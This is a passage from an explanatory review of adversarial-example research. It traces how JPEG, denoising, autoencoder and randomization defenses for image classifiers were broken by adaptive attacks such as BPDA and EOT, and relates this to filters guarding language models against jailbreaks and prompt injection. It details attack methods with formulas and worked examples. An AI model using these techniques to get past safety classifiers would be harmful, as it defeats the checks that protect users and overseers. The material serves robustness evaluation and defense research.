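# Why input-transformation defenses keep falling to adaptive attacks, and what guards around language models should learn

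## Adversarial inputs and how a defense is tested

An input-transformation defense alters every input to a machine-learning model before the model processes it, to try to remove whatever an attacker has added. It may compress a picture, smooth out its noise, or have a second model redraw it. Since about 2016, researchers have proposed such defenses for image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of categories. Most of the published defenses looked strong in their original tests but failed once an attacker took the defense into account. Companies now put filters around large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and also rely on tests to judge how well those filters work.

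### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the usual illustration, in which a network labels a picture of a panda correctly but gives a different label to a copy that looks identical to the human eye. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first reported the effect in deep neural networks, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the change that would most increase a network's error, and found that a hardly perceptible one could make the network misclassify an image. The same change could also fool a second network trained on a different part of the data, so the weakness was not specific to one training run, and an attacker could prepare an attack on one network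 and use it on another.

The formal definition has two conditions, which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, and Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give in nearly the same terms. Let x be the original image and x′ the altered copy. Let c(x′) be the label that the classifier assigns to the copy, and c\*(x) the true label of the original. Then x′ is an adversarial example if

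D(x, x′) ≤ ε  and  c(x′) ≠ c\*(x).

D measures the distance between two images, and ε (epsilon) is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack needs a particular one, which is harder to get.

The most common distance in this literature is the ℓ∞ ("L-infinity") distance, the largest change to any single number in the image. A digital color picture has three numbers for each pixel, for red, green and blue, on a scale from 0 to 255. Researchers usually rescale these to run from 0 to 1. A typical budget is 8 units on the original scale, or 8/255 (about 0.031) on the new one. Under that budget, an attacker can change a red value of 120 to anything from 112 to 128, and can change every other value in the picture by as much at the same time. Even a picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 such values,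 so the attacker can alter the image in a great many ways, although no single change is easy to see.

Without a budget limiting the attacker's changes, no classifier could withstand every attack. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points out that an attacker who may change each pixel value by more than half the pixel range can turn any picture into a uniform gray square, which no classifier could label correctly. The budget is still artificial, since a real attacker doesn't have to keep changes small. Carlini and colleagues defend it on the narrower ground that a model that fails against small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom.

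### Projected gradient descent

An attacker usually finds an adversarial example by using the loss and its gradient, which are also used to train models. The loss is a number that measures how far a model's output is from the correct answer. The gradient of the loss with respect to an image is a list of slopes, one for each value in the image, showing how quickly the loss changes as that value increases. The attacker leaves the model unchanged and uses these slopes to adjust the image so that the loss rises, whereas training adjusts the model to lower it.

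Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a fast way of doing this in a single step, now known as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It moves every value by the full budget, up or down, according to the sign of its slope. That works well if the slopes stay roughly constant across the whole budget, and often they do not. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues made the standard attack, takes many small steps and measures the slopes again after each one:

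xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, y is its true label, and θ stands for the model's parameters, which stay fixed. L is the loss, ∇ₓ L is its gradient with respect to the image, and α is the step size. If a step moves a value outside the budget, the projection Π moves it back to the nearest allowed value.

In their experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs in ten categories, Mądry and colleagues set ε to 8 and α to 2 on the 0 to 255 scale, and started from a random point within the budget. Suppose a red value was 120 in the original picture and the random start moved it to 127. In the first step, the attacker runs the picture through the network, computes the loss for the true label, and finds that the slope for this value is positive. Only the sign of the slope matters, so the value goes up by 2, to 129. The budget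 allows at most 128, so projection brings it back to 128. All the other values move in the same step, each according to the sign of its own slope, and the attacker then computes a new gradient at the new picture.

The result of a test depends heavily on the quality of the attack. Mądry and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 network to resist PGD and then measured its accuracy under several attacks.

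| Attack | Network used to compute the attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM, one step | The target itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The target itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The target itself | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A separately trained copy | 64.2% |

A model's robust accuracy is the share of inputs it still classifies correctly under attack. The network is the same in every row, yet its robust accuracy ranges from 64.2% down to 45.8%, depending on who attacks it and how. A measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true one, because a better attack might lower it. PGD is still the usual choice for these tests, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes it as the standard benchmark attack. But PGD needs a useful gradient, and many defenses have spoiled the gradient without removing the adversarial examples. Attackers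 learned to exploit this failure in 2018.

### Defenses that sit in front of the model

An input-transformation defense applies a transformation g to the input x and then runs the classifier f on the result, so the defended system is f(g(x)). *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) uses the same form with different letters. A good g should leave an ordinary picture nearly unchanged (g(x) ≈ x), so that the classifier still recognizes it, while destroying the attacker's small, finely tuned change. JPEG compression is a natural candidate because it discards fine detail that people hardly notice.

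Input transformations appeal to engineers mostly for practical reasons. In *Defense-GAN*, Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018) proposed a transformation g that rebuilds each input using a generative model trained on clean pictures. They described their method as an "add-on or pre-processing step" that works with any classifier. They argued that it should not require retraining the classifier and that it assumes nothing about how the attacker works. The main alternative, adversarial training, builds attacks into the model's training, so a team that already has a large model in service would have to train it again. Input transformations may not avoid retraining entirely, however, because Guo and colleagues found that their strongest ones worked particularly well when they also trained the network on transformed images.

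The classifier f in this formula is unchanged, so the inputs that fool it still exist. An attacker only needs to find an x′ within the budget that g maps to one of them. The defense's robustness depends on whether g rules out any such x′ or only makes one harder to find with the usual tools.

A guard around a language model is a similar add-on, a classifier or filter that checks the model's inputs, its outputs, or both. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard built at Anthropic that uses classifiers to monitor inputs and outputs and block harmful content. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), such guards are appealing because the base model needs no changes and a single filter might stop many kinds of attack. The same reasons would apply equally well to an image defense.

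An input transformation changes every input and always passes something on to the model, whereas a guard either lets the text through unaltered or replaces the answer with a refusal. An attacker therefore has to get past the guard and still obtain a useful result from the model behind it. The attack is a jailbreak if that result is dangerous instructions the model ought to refuse, and a prompt injection if it is an action the user never asked for, triggered by instructions hidden in a web page or email that the model reads. A poorly designed transformation lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures, while a poorly designed guard refuses legitimate requests. The share of harmless traffic that a guard wrongly flags is its false-positive rate.

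### What the attacker knows

A claim that a defense works means little without a threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini and colleagues treat the threat model as part of the defense, because without one there may be no experiment that could prove the claim wrong. The right threat model depends on the task. Someone trying to get malicious software past a detector wants one particular mistake, a "harmless" label, and can rewrite the program as much as they like as long as it still does its damage, so a limit of 8/255 per value has no meaning for that task.

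Most disputes are about what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the full model and the full defense and can compute gradients through both. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs. Nasr and colleagues further separate black-box attackers who receive the model's numerical scores from those who see only its final answer. Scores help a lot because the attacker can use them to see whether a failed attempt came close. A black-box attacker can also build a substitute model, attack that, and use the resulting inputs against the real model, as in the last row of the table above. A defense that withstands every white-box attack also withstands every black-box attack, but one that withstands every black-box attack may still fail against a white-box attacker.

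Security engineers have long assumed that an attacker knows how a system works. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for military ciphers. The second was that the system must not depend on secrecy and could fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. He explained that if too many people held the code tables and devices, any engagement involving one of them might compromise the system. He still allowed a secret key, which the correspondents could change. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern version, which is that security must lie only in the choice of keys and designers should treat everything else as public knowledge.

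Carlini and colleagues apply this principle to machine learning, arguing that a defender cannot reasonably count on keeping the defense algorithm secret, even when the model is a black box. A defender may keep small secrets if they are easy to replace and an attacker cannot extract them by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet these conditions, but a single random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

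Researchers have not always followed the principle, even when they cited it. Guo and colleagues used it to criticize rival defenses that make strong assumptions about the attacker, but then defined their own "gray-box" attacker as one who has the model's architecture and parameters but does not know which defense is in use. Carlini and colleagues later called resistance to an attacker unaware of the defense an "absolute bare-minimum". Such resistance does not show how well the defense will hold up once attackers know its design.

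### Static test sets and adaptive attacks

Tests of image defenses usually report robust accuracy. Tests of language-model defenses more often report attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of targets, on which the attack achieves its goal. The two figures don't always add up to 100%, because they may be calculated over different sets. In the experiment above, 20-step PGD cut accuracy from 87.3% to 45.8%, so the network was wrong on 54.2% of all test pictures. Among only the pictures it had originally classified correctly, the attack succeeded on about 47.5%, assuming that it did not accidentally correct any of the others. Guo and colleagues instead measure the share of predictions that the attack changed, whether or not they were originally right. A reader comparing two defenses needs to know which measure was used for each.

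The choice of attacks matters more than the choice of metric. A static test set is a collection of known attacks that testers reuse, unchanged, against each new defense. It takes little effort to run and makes defenses easy to compare. Nasr and colleagues found that developers of language-model defenses now commonly test this way, reusing prompts that worked against an earlier model. An adaptive attack is designed after the defense is fixed, by someone who knows how the defense works and is trying to beat it. For example, if a defense compresses images, an adaptive attacker includes that step in the search for a change that still fools the model after compression.

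Carlini and colleagues consider tests without adaptive attacks to be of very limited use. Existing attacks and their default settings were developed against earlier defenses. When one of these attacks fails against a new defense, the defense may be strong or the attack may be a poor fit, and evaluators cannot tell which from the test alone.

Adaptive testing does not completely remove the uncertainty about a defense. Athalye and colleagues note that an attacker needs to demonstrate only one way around a defense, while a defender must show that no attack can succeed. Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that, in computer security generally, observation can show that a system is insecure but cannot show that an arbitrary system is secure. Herley mentions having used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, which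 could mean that the password is safe or that nobody has tried very hard to guess it.

Running more random tests does not help much. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one random input in a billion. A million random trials have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, while an attacker who searches for it may find it quickly.

A successful attack refutes a defense's claim only if it stays within the stated threat model and contradicts that claim. An attack that lowers accuracy to 5% refutes a claim of 60% robust accuracy, but a single misclassified image does not. Failed attacks, however many, justify only as much confidence in a defense as the effort and skill behind them warrant. Mathematical proofs can partly replace this evidence, but the usual proofs cover only the particular inputs checked and changes to them up to a stated size.

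It is unclear whether the image defenses failed because the techniques were unsound or because researchers tested them poorly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all thirteen defenses they examined, most of which had already faced some form of adaptive attack. They concluded that researchers had the tools for a proper test but were not using them well, and they did not conclude that the underlying techniques had no merit. Better testing might have identified a few sound ideas early. But placing a fixed transformation in front of a vulnerable model may never have been going to work, in which case better tests would only have shown this sooner.

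## 2016 to 2017: compressing and denoising the image first

The earliest input-transformation defenses were based on the idea that an attacker's change is fine noise, so any process that discards fine detail should destroy the attack and leave the picture recognizable. JPEG compression had the added advantage that cameras and websites already used it.

### How JPEG compression might remove an attack

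Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2017), in *Keeping the Bad Guys Out*, describe JPEG compression in four steps:

1. The program converts the red, green and blue values of each pixel into one brightness value and two color values.
2. It stores the color values at a lower resolution, since the eye is less sensitive to them.
3. It cuts the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 values and applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the 64 values in a block as 64 coefficients. Each coefficient gives the strength of one wave pattern, ranging from a flat tone (the lowest frequency) to a fine checkerboard (the highest).
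4. It quantizes the coefficients, which means rounding each coefficient F to the nearest multiple of a step size q, so that F becomes q · round(F / q). The steps are generally larger for fine patterns and at lower quality settings, so many of the fine patterns end up at zero.

Most of an attacker's change should disappear in the fourth step. Suppose the step size for a fine pattern is 20. If its coefficient is 3 in the original picture and the attacker raises it to 8, both values round to 0 and the change disappears. But if the original coefficient is 8 and the attacker raises it to 12, the original rounds to 0 and the altered one to 20, so compression turns a change of 4 into a change of 20. An attacker who knows the step sizes can therefore choose changes that push coefficients across a rounding boundary.

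The usual attacks were not designed around these boundaries and tended to add a lot of high-frequency detail. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) compares JPEG with the later JPEG2000 format and attributes most of the benefit of both to the loss of high-frequency content.

### Early results with JPEG

Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, gave a geometric version of the same idea. Nearly all the photographs used to train classifiers have been JPEG-compressed, so they lie in a small part of the space of possible images. An attacker's change probably moves a picture out of that region, and compressing it again might bring it back.

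They tested this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, with one-step FGSM attacks. The network classified 58% of the clean pictures correctly. An attack that changed each pixel value by 1/255 cut accuracy to 23%, and compression raised it to 48%. At 5/255, accuracy was 11% under attack and 26% after compression, and at 10/255 it was 9% and 17%. The usual budget of 8/255 falls between the last two, where JPEG helped little.

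As a control, Dziugaite and colleagues took the changes that compression had made to each attacked picture, shuffled them among the pixels, and added them back as noise. Accuracy fell to 7%, so the recovery depended on something in the structure of JPEG compression, not just on disturbing the picture. They still called JPEG "far from a solution". They also noted that many adversarial images in earlier work by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had survived being printed on paper and photographed with a phone, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial changes are fragile.

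Das and colleagues were more optimistic. They retrained a classifier on compressed images, which they called "vaccinating" it, and made one version for each of nine quality settings. Each version then voted on the picture at all nine settings, giving 81 votes. On CIFAR-10, an FGSM attack had reduced the original classifier's accuracy from 82.9% to 29.0%, and the vote raised it to 79.6%. Against DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the label, the vote raised accuracy from 27.4% to 82.7%.

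The same group then developed SHIELD (Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues, *Shield*, 2018). It compresses each 8 by 8 pixel block at a JPEG quality chosen at random from 20, 40, 60 and 80, where 100 is the lightest compression, and combines the votes of four vaccinated networks. The random choice was meant to stop an attacker from predicting the transformation. The group tested both SHIELD and ordinary JPEG at fixed quality settings on 50,000 ImageNet pictures.

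| Attack | No defense | JPEG, quality 100 | JPEG, quality 20 | SHIELD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6% | 75.0% | 67.7% | 72.1% |
| Carlini–Wagner ℓ₂ | 10.3% | 74.4% | 67.3% | 71.9% |
| DeepFool | 9.8% | 74.4% | 67.3% | 71.9% |
| Repeated FGSM, ε = 4 | 7.5% | 52.5% | 62.4% | 65.6% |
| FGSM, ε = 4 | 18.4% | 44.0% | 55.8% | 59.3% |

Das and colleagues reported that their methods eliminate up to 98% of gray-box attacks. That figure comes from plain JPEG at quality 100 against DeepFool, which had lowered accuracy by 65.8 points. Compression restored 64.6 of those points. The equivalent figure for SHIELD is 94%.

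Surprisingly, the lightest compression did best against two attacks that the field considered strong. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, measured by the ℓ₂ distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). In this test it stopped as soon as the label flipped, as DeepFool does, so the image was barely past the boundary between labels and almost any disturbance could restore the correct one. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) makes the same observation about a different defense. These attacks are considered strong because they need very little change, but that also makes them easy to undo. Anyone attacking a defended system would accept a slightly larger change to make the wrong label harder to undo.

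### Feature squeezing

*Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) used simpler operations. Bit-depth reduction cuts the number of levels each pixel value can take. To keep i bits, the program multiplies a value between 0 and 1 by 2ⁱ − 1, rounds it, and divides by 2ⁱ − 1 again. With one bit, every value becomes 0 or 1, so a pixel at 0.1 still comes out black after an attacker raises it to 0.4. Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of its neighborhood, which removes isolated bright or dark dots. The two operations complement each other because some attacks change every pixel a little and others change a few pixels a lot.

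Xu and colleagues did not recommend using either operation alone. They noted that an attacker facing one-bit reduction could set every pixel to 0.49 or 0.51. People would see a plain gray square, but the classifier would receive whatever black-and-white picture the attacker had chosen.

Instead, they used squeezing to detect attacks. The system runs the classifier on the original picture and on each squeezed version. For each squeezed version, it adds up the differences between the predicted probabilities and those for the original. It rejects the picture if the largest total exceeds a threshold, which they set so that about 5% of legitimate training pictures would exceed it. Against eleven attacks, the best combinations detected 98% of successful adversarial examples on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet. The false-positive rate on ImageNet was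 8.3%, above the target of about 5%. Detection rates also varied greatly between attacks. On CIFAR-10, the system caught only 21% of the successful examples from FGSM, the oldest and simplest of the eleven.

### MagNet

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) replaced these fixed operations with autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input from a simpler internal description. Meng and Chen trained the autoencoders only on clean pictures, expecting them to copy normal pictures well and unusual ones badly. A "detector" rejects a picture x if the autoencoder's copy, ae(x), differs too much from x. A "reformer" passes the copy to the classifier in place of the original, to remove changes too small for the detector to catch.

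They counted a decision as correct if MagNet either rejected an adversarial picture or labeled it correctly. By that measure, it scored at least 99% against nine of ten attacks on MNIST and 92% against the other. On CIFAR-10, the scores ranged from 76% to 100%, while accuracy on clean pictures fell from 90.6% to 86.8%. *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) cites later work in which MagNet did worse against an attack that used a different distance measure, even though that attacker was also unaware of the defense.

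Meng and Chen acknowledged that MagNet was weak against a white-box attacker. When they ran the Carlini–Wagner attack through the reformer, accuracy fell to about zero. They argued that no one knew how to stop such an attacker and proposed keeping part of the defense secret, much as a cipher has a secret key. They trained eight autoencoders and picked one at random for each test. An attack computed on one of the eight left accuracy at about 81%.

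That result is weaker than it looks. Accuracy was about 0% when the defender happened to pick the autoencoder that the attacker had used and about 92% otherwise. The average was near 81% because the two matched one time in eight. The key has only eight possible values, and the evaluation did not include an attacker who tried to fool all eight autoencoders at once.

### Guo and colleagues' five transformations

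Guo and colleagues compared five transformations on ImageNet:

- **Cropping and rescaling.** The system takes 30 random crops of 90 by 90 pixels from a picture of 224 by 224, enlarges each to full size, and averages the predictions. This moves and stretches the attacker's pattern.
- **Bit-depth reduction.** It keeps three bits per value.
- **JPEG compression.** It uses quality 75.
- **Total variance minimization.** It keeps a random half of the pixel values and builds the smoothest picture that roughly agrees with them.
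- **Image quilting.** It rebuilds the picture from patches of 5 by 5 pixels, drawn from a database of one million patches of clean photographs. For each location it finds the clean patches most similar to the attacked one and uses the closest, or a random choice among the ten closest. It then cuts the overlaps so that the seams don't show.

Total variance minimization looks for the picture z that minimizes

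‖M ⊙ (z − x)‖₂ + λ · TV(z).

Here x is the incoming picture, and M is a mask with a 1 for each value kept and a 0 for each value dropped. The first term penalizes differences from the kept values. TV(z), the total variation, adds up the differences between neighboring pixels, so the second term penalizes fine detail. λ (0.03 in their tests) sets the balance between the two terms. Quilting goes further because the finished picture contains none of the attacker's pixels, but the attacker still influences which clean patches the system selects.

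When they added the transformations to an ordinary network that was 76% accurate on clean pictures, cropping gave correct labels for 40–60% of the attacked pictures, and total variance minimization and quilting for 30–40%. Retraining the network on transformed pictures helped a great deal. They concluded that their best defenses eliminated 60% of gray-box attacks and 90% of black-box attacks when the attacks changed the image by an average of about 8% of its magnitude.

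In the black-box test, the attacker computed adversarial images on a standard network trained on ordinary pictures, and the defender classified them with a network retrained on transformed pictures. The attacker didn't have the retrained network or know about the transformation. In the gray-box test, the attacker also had the retrained network but still didn't know about the transformation. That access alone reduced accuracy for cropping, total variance minimization and quilting to between 31% and 50%, depending on the attack, and JPEG and bit-depth reduction did poorly.

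Guo and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about the transformation. They argued that such an attacker would struggle against their two preferred methods, which involve random choices and steps with no usable gradient. They expected median smoothing to be weak because an attacker can compute gradients through it. They left attacks designed for their defenses to future work, and Athalye and colleagues broke these defenses a few months later, in 2018.

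### Attacks on the undefended model

Almost all the favorable results above come from the same kind of test. Researchers computed adversarial images against an undefended classifier, then passed them through the defense and counted how many still fooled the classifier. This is effectively a static test set, and it measures how well the defense stops attacks designed without taking it into account.

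The papers' labels for their attackers made this harder to see. In MagNet's main test, the attacker had every parameter of the classifier but ignored the defense. Meng and Chen called this a black-box attack. Das and colleagues called essentially the same attacker gray-box, and used "black-box" for one who had the original network but not the vaccinated versions. Xu and colleagues used "powerful" for an attacker who had full access to the classifier but didn't know about squeezing.

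### The first adaptive attacks

Attackers who took the defenses into account began to publish in the same year. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten published methods for detecting adversarial examples, using a construction that He, Wei and colleagues (2017) explain and reuse in *Adversarial Example Defenses*. Suppose a classifier gives each of N categories a score F(x)ᵢ, and D(x) is positive whenever a detector flags the picture. The attacker adds a category N + 1, meaning "adversarial", with the score

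(D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ F(x)ⱼ.

If the detector flags the picture, the multiplier is above 1 and the new category scores highest, as long as the highest ordinary score is positive. This combines the classifier and detector into a single classifier, and an ordinary attack that targets any wrong label other than N + 1 defeats both.

Warren He and colleagues tested whether several weak defenses could form a strong one. They combined three detectors that other researchers had designed separately, and rejected an image if any detector flagged it. On CIFAR-10, the average ℓ₂ change needed to fool the system rose only from 0.11 to 0.18, which was still imperceptible. One reason is that the detectors shared weaknesses. In one pairing, examples made to fool one detector also fooled the other 96% of the time, although in other pairings the rate was as low as 18%.

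They also attacked feature squeezing. Rounding leaves no gradient to follow, so they ran the search on the network without rounding, checked at each step whether the rounded picture also fooled the network, and restarted from many random points. To beat the full detector, they kept only pictures whose predictions changed little after squeezing. They succeeded on every picture in the tests below, which are listed with the average ℓ₂ change.

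| Dataset | No defense | Bit-depth reduction | Median smoothing, 2 × 2 | Combined detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 1.57 | 4.76 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.205 | 0.601 |

Smoothing barely increased the change an attacker had to make to the image. Bit-depth reduction made the necessary change several times larger, but on color photographs it was still too small to see.

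Xu and colleagues disputed what this meant for their defense. They reran the attack on MNIST against a newer version of the detector with a much stricter threshold, and it succeeded 68% of the time. Many of the resulting digits looked obviously tampered with, and when Xu's team limited the change to any pixel to 0.3, a common budget for MNIST, success fell to 1%. Their objection to the missing budget was fair, but the attack they limited was built to keep the ℓ₂ distance small, so its failure is weak evidence about an attack designed for a per-pixel limit. They also tried randomizing the rounding cutoff, which reduced the success rate without the pixel limit to 17%, but an attacker who optimized against three cutoffs at once raised it to 47%.

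Das and colleagues describe a similar attack on JPEG compression by Shin and Song. Shin and Song replaced the rounding step with a smooth approximation so that gradients could pass through it, and searched for image changes that would survive several quality settings. Das and colleagues objected that the results were preliminary, covered only 1,000 images, and might not carry over to SHIELD's random compression, but they did not report trying the attack on SHIELD.

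Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, broke MagNet under its own threat model, in which the attacker knows the design but not the defender's parameters. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own and searched for a small change that would fool all of them together. They also made their own detectors stricter than the defender's, so that an image that passed theirs would probably pass the real ones. The attack produced its chosen wrong label 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. The average ℓ₂ change was 2.25 on MNIST and 0.45 on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.64 and 0.30 for an undefended classifier.

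Carlini and Wagner advised anyone relying on secret parameters to test against attacks computed on a copy of the defense. They also broke APE-GAN, which uses a generative network to clean the picture, by including that network in the attack's calculations. The attack succeeded every time. The adversarial pictures were an average distance of 4.3 from the originals before cleaning and 5.8 afterward, so cleaning made the attacker's change larger.

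## 2018: how attacks recovered the gradients these defenses hid

Carlini and Wagner broke MagNet and APE-GAN with ordinary gradient attacks. Both defenses clean the picture with a neural network, and an attacker can compute gradients through that network as easily as through the classifier behind it. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues showed that attackers can also get around missing gradients and random choices, which Guo and colleagues had counted on to stop an attacker who knew their defense.

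"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" introduced the term "obfuscated gradients" for defenses whose design leaves an attacker without a useful gradient even though adversarial examples still exist. Researchers already used the broader term "gradient masking" for any model without useful gradients, and knew that masking gradients was an incomplete defense.

Athalye and colleagues distinguished three kinds of obfuscated gradients. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because the defense includes a step such as rounding. Attacks get around them with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Stochastic gradients change at random each time the defense runs, and the remedy is Expectation over Transformation (EOT). Vanishing or exploding gradients shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control over a very long computation, and the remedy is reparameterization.

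### Shattered gradients and BPDA

A one-pixel image can illustrate how BPDA works. The pixel has a value x between 0 and 1, and a defense g rounds it to the nearest multiple of 0.25. The classifier f changes its label when its input exceeds 0.6, and below 0.6 its loss rises steadily with the input. The original x is 0.60, which g rounds to 0.50, so f gives the correct label. The attacker may change x by at most 0.031.

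PGD makes no progress here. If x moves slightly from 0.60, the classifier still receives 0.50, so the loss doesn't change and its gradient is zero. PGD multiplies its step size by the sign of the gradient, which is also zero, so x stays at 0.60 however many steps the attacker takes. Yet the budget does contain an adversarial example, because any x above 0.625 rounds to 0.75.

Computing a gradient takes two passes. The forward pass runs the input through the defense and the classifier to get the loss. The backward pass works from the loss back to the input, multiplying together the slopes of each step. BPDA keeps the real defense in the forward pass and replaces it with a smooth stand-in in the backward pass. The simplest stand-in is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has a slope of 1.

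With the identity as the stand-in and steps of 0.01, the attack on the single pixel goes as follows.

| Steps taken | x | Value the classifier receives | True gradient | Gradient under BPDA | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0 | Positive | Correct |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0 | Positive | Correct |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0 | Positive | Correct |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.75 | – | – | Wrong |

The total change is 0.03, which is within the budget. Rounding did make the attack slightly harder, since without it the first step would have been enough. It would also have protected a pixel that started at 0.57, because the nearest rounding boundary is 0.055 away. But a real picture has thousands of values, and if they are spread evenly over the scale, about a quarter lie within 0.031 of a boundary. Pushing one of these across its boundary changes the classifier's input by 0.25, about eight times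 the budget.

For a full picture, the exact gradient is

∇ₓ L(f(g(x)), y) = J(x)ᵀ · ∇ᵤ L(f(u), y), where u = g(x).

J(x) is a table of slopes that gives the effect of each input value on each output value of the defense. For a rounding defense, it is zero almost everywhere. BPDA with the identity replaces J(x) with the identity matrix, which leaves

∇ₓ L(f(g(x)), y) ≈ ∇ᵤ L(f(u), y), where u = g(x).

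The attacker cleans the picture with the real defense, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned picture, and uses that gradient to adjust the uncleaned one.

The general form of BPDA works for any step without a useful derivative, as long as the attacker can find a smooth function that behaves similarly. The attacker must use this function only on the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used it on both passes, they were no longer attacking the real system, and the attack failed completely against one defense and was many times less effective against another. BPDA also tends to need more steps than usual because each gradient is slightly wrong.

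They needed the general form for thermometer encoding, a defense by Buckman and colleagues. It turns each pixel value into a row of l zeros and ones, in which the k-th entry is 1 if x is greater than k/l. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The result is no longer a picture, so the identity cannot stand in for the defense. Athalye's team used

min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1),

which begins to rise gradually at the point where the real entry jumps from 0 to 1.

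The designers had reported 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031 for the encoding alone, and 80% when they combined it with adversarial training. BPDA reduced these figures to 0% and 30%. A network adversarially trained without the encoding kept 47% accuracy, so adding the encoding made the network weaker. The designers had trained the combined version against their own attack, which was much weaker than BPDA.

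### Why a usable defense is easy to approximate

A defense that applies a transformation g to each input x before an existing classifier has to keep g(x) close to x, or the classifier would mislabel ordinary pictures. Because g(x) is close to x, an attacker can treat g as the identity on the backward pass.

Two functions can have close values but very different slopes. In the example above, rounding stays within 0.125 of its input, yet its slope is zero almost everywhere, while the identity has a slope of 1. The approximation works because the two functions change by the same amount on average. Suppose an attacker raises many evenly spread values by 0.01. About 4% of them cross a rounding boundary, and each of those rises by 0.25, so the average rise is 0.01, the same as without rounding. Athalye and colleagues say less formally that the approximate gradient is imperfect but useful when averaged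 over many steps.

A defender could make the identity function a worse approximation of g by letting g change the picture more, but this would usually reduce accuracy on clean pictures, as heavy JPEG compression did. Retraining the classifier on transformed pictures reduces this loss, though the transformed picture must still contain the information needed to label it. An attacker who knows the transformation can also look for a better approximation, as with thermometer encoding.

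BPDA only restores the attacker's ability to search for adversarial examples. If a transformation had removed every one within the budget, BPDA would find none, so its success shows that some remained.

The identity function is still the usual stand-in for a defense. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) describes it as typical for defenses that rebuild images with a generative model, and *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) uses it for an audio defense.

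### Stochastic gradients and EOT

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, used a simple defense that enlarges a 299 by 299 pixel picture to a random size of up to 330 by 330, then places it at random within a 331 by 331 frame and fills the rest with zeros. A picture resized to r by r pixels has (331 − r + 1)² possible positions, which adds up to 12,528 patterns over all the sizes. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that the defense, combined with an adversarially trained network, came second in a contest at NIPS 2017, a leading machine-learning conference. It scored 0.924, compared with 0.773 for adversarial training alone.

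This defense changes each picture's size and position at random, so a gradient computed on one run may be wrong for the next. Xie's team tested attacks that took the randomization into account by trying to fool the network under 21 fixed patterns of size and position at once. The most damaging of these reduced an Inception-v3 network's accuracy to 32.8% on pictures it had originally classified correctly. The team did not try an attack on all 12,528 patterns, which they called "computationally impossible".

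EOT does not need to cover every pattern. The attacker aims to raise the average loss over the random transformations t, and the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇ₓ Eₜ[ L(f(t(x)), y) ] = Eₜ[ ∇ₓ L(f(t(x)), y) ] ≈ (1/k) · Σᵢ ∇ₓ L(f(tᵢ(x)), y).

Eₜ is the average over all the transformations the defense might use, and t₁ to tₖ are k random draws from them. The attacker makes new draws at every step, so the attack cannot settle on a change that works under only a few transformations.

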